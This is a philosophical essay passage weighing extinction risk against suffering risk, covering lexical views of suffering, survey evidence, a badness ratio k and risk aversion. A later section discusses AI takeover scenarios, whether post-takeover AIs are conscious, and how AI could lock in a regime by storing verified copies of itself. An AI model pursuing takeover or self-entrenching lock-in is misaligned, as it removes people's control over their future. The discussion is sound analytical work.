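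A hundred people in scalding water at 199.99 degrees Fahrenheit would surely be worse than one person in water at 200 degrees, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse again. If every such step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then some number of people in mildly uncomfortable water is worse than the one person in agony. By similar reasoning, if a pleasant day can make up for a mild pain, and enough mild pains are worse than a torture, then enough pleasant days can make up for a torture.

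Going from 200 to 110 degrees in steps of a hundredth of a degree takes 9,000 steps. If each step has a hundred times as many people as the one before, the last group has 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ members, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But perhaps 0.1% more people would be enough to cancel such a tiny relief, and then the last group would have only about 8,000 members. The argument works with either number. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that some exchange rate exists, and k could still be almost anything.

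Defenders of lexical views can deny that every step makes things worse. Bentham's Bulldog replies that they must then accept one of two strange claims. Either a pain can become imperceptibly milder and last 100,000 times as long without becoming worse, or it can become imperceptibly shorter and affect 100,000 times as many people without becoming worse. At least one must hold because, if both were false, one could keep making things worse by cutting a ten-minute pain to one second in small steps, then making it slightly milder but ten minutes long again.

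A commenter on the post answers that agony is a different kind of state from discomfort. A trillion low-frequency radio waves can't knock an electron loose as a single gamma ray can, and a speck of dust stimulates different nerve fibres from torture. The physics example shows that thresholds can exist in nature, but the biological one seems to put the threshold in the wrong place. The different fibres separate touch from pain, while a lexical view needs a boundary between severe pain and slightly more severe pain, and the same kinds of fibre presumably respond to both.

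Other defenders draw the line where suffering becomes unbearable, or where the person would no longer consent to it for any reward. This is more convincing, because something important changes at that point even if the pain increases only slightly. But tolerance varies from hour to hour. Someone who could bear a pain after a good night's sleep might find it unbearable the next day, and it would be odd if nothing could ever make up for that difference.

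The threshold might also be vague, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Bentham's Bulldog objects that it can't be vague whether something is infinitely bad. He mostly asserts this, and someone who thinks "unbearable" is vague has little reason to agree.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* responds differently to a related counterexample by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. It denies that minor pains in different people add up to something worse than torture. It also points out that classical utilitarianism also implies that a century of torture can be better than enough minor pains, so opponents of lexical views have an unattractive conclusion of their own to explain.

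Risk causes a more practical problem for lexical views. If preventing torture always comes before preventing minor pains, then a minute chance of preventing one torture is worth more than sparing everybody on Earth a stubbed toe. Almost any choice slightly changes somebody's risk of agony, so minor pains and pleasures would almost never affect a decision. A defender can ignore very small probabilities, but they add up. If a billion separate choices each carry a one-in-a-billion risk of torture, the chance that at least one torture happens is about 63%. Someone who ignored the risk every time would have accepted a probable torture without giving it any weight. This seems a worse problem than the small steps, because people take such risks whenever they drive somewhere for fun.

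Bentham's Bulldog also distrusts the intuition that dust specks could never outweigh torture, because people can't picture large numbers and will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. This is fair, but it applies equally to intuitions on the other side. Someone who feels that a trillion happy lives must outweigh one life of torture isn't picturing a trillion lives either. Mogensen's two most disputed premises both concern unlimited numbers of slightly bad lives, and nobody's intuitions about those deserve much trust.

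### What majorities can show about a moral question

A majority can believe something false about morality, as majorities in many societies once did about slavery. The survey participants also contradicted themselves. In one of the nine experiments, they compared 1,000 people at −100 with those same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average they preferred the larger population, which had slightly higher average happiness but twice as many people in torment. Yet when asked in general terms whether it would be good for such people to come into existence, participants said it would be bad. Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from the answers.

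Surveys are more useful for checking the arguments. Philosophers often support a premise by saying that most people find it plausible, as Mogensen does with premises 4 and 5, and a survey can test whether they do. Experiments can also show when an intuition depends on something irrelevant, such as whether people answer with a percentage or a multiplier. Such an intuition deserves less weight, even if philosophers share it.

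When a general principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should usually keep the principle, since a true principle that covers hundreds of cases will seem wrong in a few of them by chance. *Concrete Over Abstract* (Schoenegger and Grodeck, 2022) studied such conflicts with 543 people, who endorsed general principles about populations and then judged particular cases. They tended to favour their judgements about the cases over the principles. That doesn't settle who is right, but surveying the same people about cases and about principles could support opposite views.

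Majority opinion has a stronger claim to matter in politics. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes what democratic institutions would do if they represented people's views, without claiming that they would be right to do it. It cites the preference for fewer unhappy people, Tomasik's survey and the 100-to-1 pilot as signs that such institutions would put preventing terrible futures ahead of creating very large happy ones. It also mentions a Future of Life Institute survey of 14,866 people, in which "minimizing suffering" was the most popular choice for a future civilisation's most important aim, though only about a third chose it.

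A government that wanted to follow public opinion would get different answers depending on which question it asked. Founding settlements on other planets resembles pressing the button, and the pilot suggests that people would want very good odds before agreeing to it. Protecting an existing civilisation is closer to judging whether a mixed world is worth having, and respondents who were asked about that accepted a much smaller majority of happy people.

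## How the extinction of humanity differs from one person's death

When someone in a time trade-off chooses to die now, only their life ends. Their children still grow up, their colleagues finish the work, and other people are born. Zero on a health scale means only that one person has no more time. The funder's calculation also gave extinction a value of 0, but that 0 stood for a world with no people in it. A health survey can measure how far a state lies below one person's death, but not how far extinction lies below a good future.

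Humanity outlives its members because they die at different times. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how the risks of death and extinction make people impatient, adds that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but can't make up for extinction this way.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and thought that the second would be many times worse. According to David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the death of the last 1% also means that vast numbers of future people never live, projects stay unfinished, and there are no more nations, families, art or science. Extinction therefore adds these losses to the deaths of everyone alive. However, Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, points out that extinction could be good for people in the last stages of an agonising illness.

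### What each view counts

Suppose 8 billion people are alive and each would gain 30 units of wellbeing by living out their life. If humanity survives, another 800 billion people will live, with 60 units each. Extinction tomorrow would deprive the living of 240 billion units and prevent future lives worth 48,000 billion.

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so the deaths make up only 0.5% of the loss. If the 800 billion future lives had a wellbeing of −60 instead, the living would still lose 240 billion units through extinction, but it would prevent 48,000 billion units of misery and so be much better on this view.

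Other views leave out some of these lives:

| View | Deaths of the 8 billion | 800 billion good lives never lived | 800 billion miserable lives never lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | a loss | a loss | a gain |
| Only people who exist anyway matter | a loss | no difference | no difference |
| Asymmetry | a loss | no difference | a gain |

If the only people who matter are those who exist anyway, extinction is a loss of 240 billion units whatever the future would have been like. Survival is then better even if it leads to 800 billion lives of misery, as long as the misery starts after everyone now alive has died. Few people would accept that. The procreation asymmetry avoids this result because it counts the miserable lives.

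The choice of view also affects whether the badness ratio k has a finite value. Calculating k involves dividing by how much better a good future is than extinction. If extra good lives count for nothing, and we set aside the deaths of people alive today, that difference isn't positive, so k has no finite value. The same is true of k on lexical views.

Even on the total view, the size of the loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Handfield, in *A good exit*, notes that the stars will eventually go out, so the alternative to extinction is always a later extinction. Thorstad models this with a constant risk r of extinction in each century and a constant value v for each century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is then

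v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%. It is worth more if the risk is high now but later falls, though Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that it will.

A similar problem comes up with individual deaths. If a bus kills a young pedestrian, the most similar history in which she survives the collision may be one in which she dies of her injuries a few weeks later. Her death would then look like a small loss. Mogensen adopts the philosopher Jeff McMahan's solution of imagining that the bus was never there. Under this approach, extinction is compared with a history in which the threat never arose, rather than one in which a few people survive in the ruins.

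The total view must also count the wellbeing of animals. Mogensen cites an average fall of 28% in the numbers of land vertebrates over forty years, so wild animals might be far more numerous without people. That would count in favour of human extinction if their lives are worth living, and against it if their lives are miserable. Extinction would also end farming, which in the United States alone produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. So someone who accepts the total view can't call extinction bad without taking a position on how animals feel. Michael Da Silva adds that a large enough gain for the present generation could offset the loss of future wellbeing, so on this kind of view extinction isn't necessarily bad even if future lives would be good.

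### Whether the asymmetry makes an empty world best

Mogensen's example of three worlds showed earlier that, under the asymmetry, adding some miserable lives alongside good ones need not make things worse, because the extra good lives can cancel out something bad.

But they can cancel out something good as well. In another of Mogensen's examples, the numbers are again levels of lifetime wellbeing:

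| | Person alive now | Future person |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | does not exist |
| Survival, unequal | 6 | 1 |
| Survival, equal | 5 | 5 |

In the unequal world, the person alive now gains from survival, perhaps because somebody carries on her work. The equal world is plausibly better than the unequal one, because the same people exist and total wellbeing is higher and equally shared. By the asymmetry, however, the equal world is not better than extinction, since it only adds a life worth living. So the unequal world can't be better than extinction either, because then the equal world would be too.

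The asymmetry therefore makes it hard to say that a populated world is better than an empty one, although it doesn't imply that an empty world is best. This is awkward for anyone who wants to protect humanity, because extinction would not be worse than survival even if survival benefited the living and every new life were good.

Johann Frick, who defends the asymmetry, tries to avoid this cancelling by making the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes were available. Mogensen objects that an outcome can come about without anyone choosing it, and then there are no options for the ranking to depend on.

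Under the asymmetry, a future in which every new life is miserable is worse than an empty world, unless it brings a large benefit to people who would exist anyway. If a future has both happy and miserable lives, the asymmetry alone doesn't determine how many miserable lives would make it worse than an empty world.

### Whether nonexistence can be better or worse for anyone

If humanity dies out, the 800 billion people in the example never exist, so it is unclear whether extinction harms them. David Heyd holds that nobody can be better or worse off for having come into existence. Theron Pummer's *The Worseness of Nonexistence* calls the opposite view comparativism and lists Hare, Roberts, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve among its supporters. Pummer also defends it, and suggests that failing to create a person can be as bad as cutting an existing person's life short. If so, the people who never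 exist would count in much the same way as those who die.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Better to Be than Not to Be?* (2012) discusses a worry about comparativism that Parfit and Broome share. If existing is better for Alice than never existing, then never existing would seemingly have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Alice for it to be worse for.

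Rabinowicz replies that the second claim doesn't follow. Since Alice exists, people can compare her life with her never having lived and judge the life better for her. That doesn't commit them to saying that, if she had never existed, something would have been bad for her. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, go further and object that the main premise of the metaphysical case against comparativism would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone, even when the person exists in both.

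A world can be worse without being worse for anybody. Broome doubts that existence can be better or worse for a person, yet he also asks how low a new person's wellbeing must be to make the world worse. The hardest case for people who reject the comparison between existing and never existing is a child who lives only to suffer torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering goes too far when it claims, in its *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"*, that they can't call a world with this child worse than a world with nobody in it.

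The comparison between existence and nonexistence matters more to someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. If they also deny that existence can be worse for the child than nonexistence, they can't say that creating the child makes things worse. They must then allow the comparison, accept that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anybody, or accept that the torture doesn't count against creating the child. Some philosophers allow the comparison only for bad lives, which would support the asymmetry, but they need to explain how a bad life can be worse than nonexistence if a good life can't be better.

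### Shared projects and cultures

Someone who doesn't care about creating new people may still want humanity to continue. James Lenman, whose argument Handfield describes, compares the prospect of imminent extinction to finding out that one can't have the children one had hoped for. Scientists, reformers and parents all do things that can fully succeed only if later people exist. Samuel Scheffler goes further and thinks that people need humanity to have a future to find much value even in ordinary activities.

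Handfield considers this the most powerful reason to prolong human existence. But extinction is inevitable, and whenever it happens, some generation will have its projects cut short. A delay spares one generation and passes the loss to another, which would not otherwise have existed. Each generation therefore has a strong reason to put off the end, while an impartial observer sees the same kind of loss in every possible history. One might reply that a longer history also lets people complete more projects before the end, and that the last generation's loss is no objection to this.

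These attachments can conflict with the interests of future people. Handfield assumes that it is better for a population not to exist if everyone in it would have a sufficiently wretched life. Preventing such a future might require the last people who could do it to give up their own hopes for their work and culture.

Frick has also argued that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, because of its unusual capacity for thought, feeling and morality. He draws on G. A. Cohen's idea that people should keep valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. Mogensen doubts that this idea would justify humanity's survival if it meant vast suffering, because Cohen applied it only to things that are valuable on the whole and excluded unjust institutions. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy. Even someone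 who finds Nozick's judgment of the past too harsh could agree that humanity would have a weak claim to preservation if its future were mostly torment.

### What surveys have found

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the two wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a reported total of 2,507 British students and members of the British and US public. In a preliminary study, 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad.

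The main experiments used three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. (Schubert and colleagues lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.) Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first two or the last two differed more in badness. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

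In the earlier example, each of 8 billion people would lose 30 units of wellbeing by dying. Going from no deaths to 80% means a loss of 192 billion units, and going from 80% to 100% means a further loss of 48 billion. Someone who counts only the deaths should therefore consider the first step worse. On the total view, the second step also eliminates 48,000 billion units of future wellbeing, which makes its loss about 250 times as large as the first.

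The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

| What participants read | British public | US public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The same, but about zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| A reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

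Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims unless something directs their attention to the future. The sterility version supports this, since nobody in it dies early, although its effect in the US sample narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder is a less neutral test because it may have hinted at the expected answer. Participants were told to consider the long-term consequences, and then that extinction would leave "no future for humanity". In a blog post about the research, Schubert (2019) suggests that ordinary people's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because few have thought much about it.

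People who had made existential risk their main cause answered differently without any prompt. Of the 28 who saw only the three outcomes and ranked them as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes differently, who made up 17% of the British group that saw only the three outcomes and 34% of the equivalent student group. Some of them may not have thought extinction was the worst outcome. The experiments also included a utopia but no dystopia, which is a bigger limitation for comparing extinction with futures worse than death. A description of a terrible future would probably make extinction seem less bad, since people in the preliminary study who expected a better future also thought extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51).

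Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly match the three parts of extinction's badness: the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die.

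Most participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, so their answers are partly about the event of dying out rather than the empty world afterwards. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad.

No published survey appears to include a question comparing extinction with a permanently terrible future. The Center for Reducing Suffering has called for studies with direct questions about astronomically large populations.

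The closest evidence is an informal poll of 1,090 people by the blog Slate Star Codex, *Survey Results* (2016). It asked how certain of going to heaven people would have to be before they preferred a world with heaven and hell to one where death brings oblivion. This is the standard gamble for states worse than dead, with eternity in place of ten years, so an answer below 100% gives a value of k. But 320 people required complete certainty, which allows no finite k, and 69 would accept certain damnation, so they either preferred hell to oblivion or didn't take the question literally.

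These answers can't replace a survey about humanity's future. Respondents were told to consider only their own interests, and they were mostly followers of the blog. One commenter said that some versions of hell sounded fairly entertaining, so people were not all imagining the same thing. Respondents' answers to different questions about suffering and oblivion were only weakly related.

Surveys about AI usually ask how likely a disaster is, not how bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, whose average answer before the event was 50.5%. The question combines extinction and disempowerment,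 so the answers can't show which people consider worse. It also doesn't separate futures where people have permanently lost control but live in comfort from those where they live in misery.

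## Ranking suffering risks against extinction risks from AI

To decide which risk to reduce first, a funder needs a reliable value for the badness ratio k, but also needs to know how likely each kind of future is and how much each project would change those odds. The earlier example assumed that every world saved from extinction turns out well, which overstates the value of the project that reduces extinction risk.

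Set extinction at 0, a good future at 1 and a suffering future at −k. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 79% chance of a good future, a 20% chance of one worth nothing on balance and a 1% chance of a suffering future. (These are made-up numbers to show how the calculation works, not forecasts.) The expected value of survival is then

0.79 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.01 × (−k) = 0.79 − 0.01k

Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (0.79 − 0.01k). Moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from the suffering future to the good one is worth 0.001 × (1 + k).

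| k | Value of the extinction project | Value of the suffering project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0020 |
| 6.3 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |
| 39 | 0.0040 | 0.0400 |
| 79 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| 100 | −0.0021 | 0.1010 |

The suffering project is the better choice once k exceeds about 6.3. If k exceeds 79, survival has a negative expected value, so the extinction project does harm by the funder's own estimates.

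Health valuation suggests two upper limits for k, and they rank the projects in opposite orders. If values stop at −1, as in the composite time trade-off, k is at most 1, and at that limit the extinction project is worth about four times as much as the suffering project. If values can go down to −39, as in the British survey of the 1990s, k can be as high as 39, and at that limit the suffering project is worth about ten times as much as the extinction project. Both limits come from the design of a survey task, so neither is evidence about how bad a terrible future would be.

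These limits apply to one year of one person's life, while k compares whole futures. Suppose the good future has ten billion people for a million years, and the suffering future has 100 billion digital minds for the same time. Even if a year of suffering is only as bad as a good year is good, k is 10 and the suffering project ranks higher. But if the suffering future lasts only 10,000 years, it contains a tenth as many years of life as the good one. Then, even if a year of suffering is 39 times as bad as a good year is good, k is only 3.9 and the extinction project ranks higher.

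### What extinction by AI would leave behind

The calculation assumes that extinction leaves nothing good or bad behind. This assumption fits a pandemic better than an AI takeover, because an AI that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation.

This caused confusion in March 2025, when users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated during *Existential Choices Debate Week* whether extra effort should go into preventing "our" extinction or into improving the futures in which "we" survive. The organisers defined "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth. In the written discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill pointed out that, under this definition, an AI takeover could kill every human without counting as extinction. Most work on AI safety would then count as improving futures in which "we" survive.

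Participants' estimates for this century show how much the definition matters:

| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The forum user finm | Extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, with surviving AIs counted as life | much less than 1% |
| MacAskill | Passing a point of no return for such extinction | 1% to 5% |
| Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development | Misaligned superintelligent AI wiping out the biosphere, if no enforced global moratorium prevents it | about 90% |

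MacAskill had in mind an event that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of advanced technology ever evolves again. Definitions explain only part of the gap between 1% and 90%. Colbourn thinks people probably can't align superintelligent AI at all, but other participants disagreed.

Surveys of experts don't give a funder the probability of extinction or of a suffering future needed for the calculation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 40% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but such an AI might fail to gain power, or gain it without killing anyone. The median of 5% from the same survey and the average of 50.5% from the Harvard audience come from questions that combine extinction with permanent disempowerment.

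Whether the AIs in an AI civilisation would feel anything is just as uncertain. Tremlett intended "extinction" to include a world with only non-conscious AIs, and Colbourn expects such a world. MacAskill puts the chance of many conscious AIs after a takeover at 80% or more. Rendall and colleagues warn against the related mistake of thinking that an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. An AI that feels nothing can still plan and take the resources people need to live.

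The difference can change the ranking. Suppose that 5% of AI takeovers lead to a suffering future and the rest to one worth nothing, again as made-up numbers. A takeover then has an expected value of −0.05k, so preventing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth

0.01 × (0.79 − 0.01k + 0.05k) = 0.01 × (0.79 + 0.04k)

This is positive for every k and grows as k rises. The suffering project ranks higher only when k exceeds 11.5, compared with 6.3 before. People who think suffering matters far more than happiness therefore have a reason to prevent an AI takeover that may not apply to a deadly pandemic. The conclusion would reverse if AI takeovers led to suffering less often than human survival does.

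### Whether survival is good on balance

Lukas Gloor, a researcher who has written about suffering risks since the 2010s, develops this distinction between AI and other threats. He calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. He guesses that a view is downside-focused if it treats preventing extreme suffering as roughly 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, he thinks there is usually more to gain from creating a large happy future than from preventing a terrible one.

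One critic objected that the label groups together people who would disagree about almost everything. Someone who gives happiness no weight might welcome an empty universe, while someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness would want humanity to spread to the stars. Gloor replied that, in practice, views about the long-term future recommend two main clusters of projects. The made-up example partly supports the critic. The funder picks the same project whether k is 20 or 200, but survival is good when k is 20 and bad when it is 200.

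Gloor argues that preventing nuclear war or pandemics is an unpromising way to reduce suffering, because the greatest suffering would probably come from a civilisation that spread through space, and extinction would prevent that. He thinks 80% to 90% of large nuclear or biological catastrophes would only delay space settlement, because survivors would eventually rebuild. Preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise certainly happen therefore makes settlement 10 to 20 percentage points more likely. If the catastrophe had only a 5% chance of happening, preventing it makes settlement at most one point more likely. Prevention could also reduce suffering, since a civilisation that had rebuilt after a collapse might have worse values or less stable politics. Gloor tentatively thinks the effect of making settlement more likely is larger, but says he knows less about this part of the argument than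 about the rest, and relied on other people's judgement about recovery.

He does not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. Most people want humanity to continue, and they would also support some ways to prevent terrible futures. He adds that morality may include a duty to respect other people's goals in life as well as a duty to reduce suffering, and extinction would thwart nearly everyone's goals.

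In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) took the more optimistic side. Among other questions, they considered what follows from adding up the welfare of all sentient beings alive today and extrapolating to the future. This is a weak basis for optimism, since animals far outnumber people and many of them may have bad lives.

A better argument is that far more people want to fill the future with happiness than with suffering. Forethought likewise expects only a few future actors to try to maximise what is bad. Gloor himself agrees that the very best outcomes are much more likely than the very worst, because a civilisation would aim for the best ones, while the worst require things to go wrong in specific ways. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in Tremlett's symposium, gives suffering risks low priority because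 he expects suffering to be a very small part of what people's descendants do with the energy they control. He is less confident about the extremes, because maximum suffering seems awful to him and maximum pleasure doesn't seem especially good.

The weakness of this argument is that large-scale suffering can occur without anybody intending it. Factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, and the animals' misery is a side effect. Digital minds that did useful work could also suffer as a side effect.

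Brauner and Grosse-Holz drew several replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. One critic argued that the expected value of preventing extinction is not robustly positive, and that reducing suffering risks or improving civilisation's long-term course is more promising. A team that had agreed in advance to argue against the optimistic view questioned the calculation's more basic assumption that a finite number can represent any amount of suffering, and saw no compelling reason to accept it. One of its members still concluded that preventing extinction is probably good, because somebody is more likely to deliberately make the future wonderful than to deliberately make it terrible.

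The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the example, survival is good on balance if k is below 79, but preventing extinction is the better project only if k is below 6.3. If k is 20, Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right that survival is good on balance, but the funder should still spend the money on preventing suffering.

Others defend survival because it leaves choices open. If humanity lives on, wiser descendants can work out whether happiness outweighs suffering, and can stay on Earth if they decide it doesn't. Gloor thinks this argument works only for futures where vast suffering is already unlikely, because descendants careful and compassionate enough to hold back would rarely cause it. The danger lies in futures where such people have lost control and can't make that choice. He grants that the argument still has some force, since future people will know more and may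 find risks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Futures between the extremes

The example has three kinds of surviving future, with nothing in between. Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, requires an even simpler assumption, which Forethought calls "Dichotomy". Under Dichotomy, almost every likely future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action can produce anything else.

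Forethought tests the Maxipok rule with a hypothetical choice about world government. In the example, there is a 1% chance that terrorists with advanced bioweapons will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a future with neither extinction nor world government has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as a catastrophe.

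Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the future when people avoid it, the change in expected value is

(P after − P before) × K before + P after × (K after − K before)

For the world government, this gives 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. The formula is useful for comparing survival with quality, but it measures everything relative to catastrophe, as if all catastrophes were equally bad. Bostrom's definition puts extinction and permanent misery in the same category, so an action that turned a suffering future into an empty one would change neither P nor K. In the funder's calculation, the same action is worth k per unit of probability.

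Resources may also end up divided between groups, with one filling its part of space with happy people and another filling its part with misery. The total value could then lie anywhere between the extremes. Gloor makes a similar point about a future in which 99% of people are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. If each sufferer's life is 39 times as bad as a happy life is good, the average life is worth 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.6 of a happy one, so the future is clearly good on views that let happiness outweigh suffering. But if the population is astronomically large, that future still contains astronomical suffering. Counting only futures that are bad overall therefore understates how much suffering there is to prevent, and almost everybody could support helping the 1% while keeping the other 99% well off.

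Dichotomy would be more plausible if value had a ceiling. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion free and happy people in a world where war and environmental destruction have ended. Few people would give this up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that making a wonderful society much larger adds little value.

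Making a hell larger seems different. Suppose the solar system will soon hold a huge number of beings in agony, and using a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this starts or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, which Forethought finds fairly plausible, using the technology makes sense only if the chance of the painless ending is more than 90%.

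If good has a ceiling and bad has no floor, k could be enormous. A civilisation from Earth could reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia around one star already comes close to the ceiling, a universe optimised for misery could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good, and a one in 10²² chance of that universe would be enough to make survival bad in expectation. Forethought presents this as a reason why a ceiling can't be used to defend Maxipok. It is also a reason to be cautious about k, because two intuitions that many people share are enough to make k larger than any number a survey could produce.

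### Aversion to risk

The analysis so far uses expected value, which weights even an unlikely terrible future strictly in proportion to its probability. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) examines what follows if people may give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Pettigrew starts with a birdwatcher who can visit one reserve, where she will certainly see 49 new species, or another, where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, permits that choice. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and transforms the probability of doing at least as well as each one. Pettigrew raises those probabilities to the power 1.5, which describes someone who would take a certain 35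 species over an even chance of 100 or none.

His model sets k at 1, since the long miserable future is exactly as bad as the long happy one is good. It also makes the happy future 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Ordinary expected value therefore favours preventing extinction by a wide margin. Raising the probabilities to the power 1.5 has a dramatic effect:

| Future | Probability | Weight after the adjustment |
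|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 7 million |

The miserable future now counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one. In this model, a moderately risk-averse person should prefer a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity over one that prevents extinction.

Pettigrew then argues that the result may apply even to people who don't mind risk. He imagines a climber who leads seven others on the same rope and must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. If decisions that could harm others should give more weight to the attitudes of the more cautious people affected, and most people are cautious, then perhaps everyone should decide about humanity's future as a cautious person would.

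Pettigrew does not endorse the conclusion and stays neutral on what to infer from it, though many readers will take it as proof that one of the premises is wrong. He shows that the ranking holds whatever the probability of extinction. At the power of 1.5, however, it reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, or if the charity that prevents extinction also does enough to improve the future.

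One critic replied that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world over a one-in-ten-million risk of misery. If the theory's appeal is that it fits people's attitudes to risk, this is a strong objection. Pettigrew answered that maximising expected value also has strange implications when probabilities are tiny. For example, it can mean choosing a minute increase in the chance of a billion-year future over saving a million lives today. Another critic pointed out that the birdwatcher might just want to avoid regret, which ordinary theory can count as a harm. This critic also argued that a utilitarian leading the climb has no reason to adopt the others' attitudes to risk.

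The size of the effect depends mostly on the probabilities. Pettigrew gives the happy future a one in 100,000 chance, and raising that to the power 1.5 makes it about 300 times smaller. In the funder's example, a good future has a 79% chance. The same adjustment lowers its weight to 0.70 and raises the weight of the suffering future from 0.01 to 0.015, so survival becomes bad when k exceeds 47, instead of 79. Risk aversion is a reason to give suffering risks more attention, but it overturns the case for survival only for someone who already thinks a very good future is extremely unlikely.

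### Tractability and neglectedness

The example assumes that the same money could cut extinction risk by one point or suffering risk by a tenth of a point. Nobody knows the real figures, and the ranking is very sensitive to them. If the suffering project cuts suffering risk by only a hundredth of a point, it ranks higher only when k exceeds 39, but if it cuts that risk by a full point, it ranks higher for any k.

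Preventing extinction has more potential supporters, since nearly everybody wants to avoid being killed. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said that the American government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he does expect spending to grow as the dangers become more obvious. But very few people care how a civilisation would use resources beyond the solar system. Extra money should achieve more on that neglected question, provided that useful work on it is possible.

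Tremlett doubted the trillion-dollar figure because officials set the value of a life for use in much smaller decisions. This objection seems right, but the broader claim about public support doesn't depend on the figure.

MacAskill argues from experience that neglected work will prove tractable. A decade earlier, he was sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were almost no places to work on it or donate to. Research and new organisations changed that. Work on suffering risks could follow the same path, but one success is modest evidence because people tend to remember the fields that took off.

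A harder problem, raised by Mogensen, is that extinction is permanent, whereas an improvement in values or institutions may fade within a few generations. Improving the far future therefore requires some event that makes the improvement last. MacAskill thinks such a "lock-in" is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, while Mogensen's first reaction was to rate extinction at least as likely. Forethought describes how AI could cause lock-in. An AI told to enforce a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and check that none had changed. The first settlers of distant star systems might also be able to defend them against almost any attacker, and so keep control indefinitely.

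Lock-in makes suffering risks worse and preventing them more valuable, because a cruel regime that would last forever has to be stopped before it starts. Colbourn objected that if misaligned AI is likely to kill everyone soon, work on values won't have time to pay off. This is a strong reason to deal with takeover first if the chance of such an extinction is 90%, as he estimates, but not if it is as low as MacAskill estimates.

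### When k itself is uncertain

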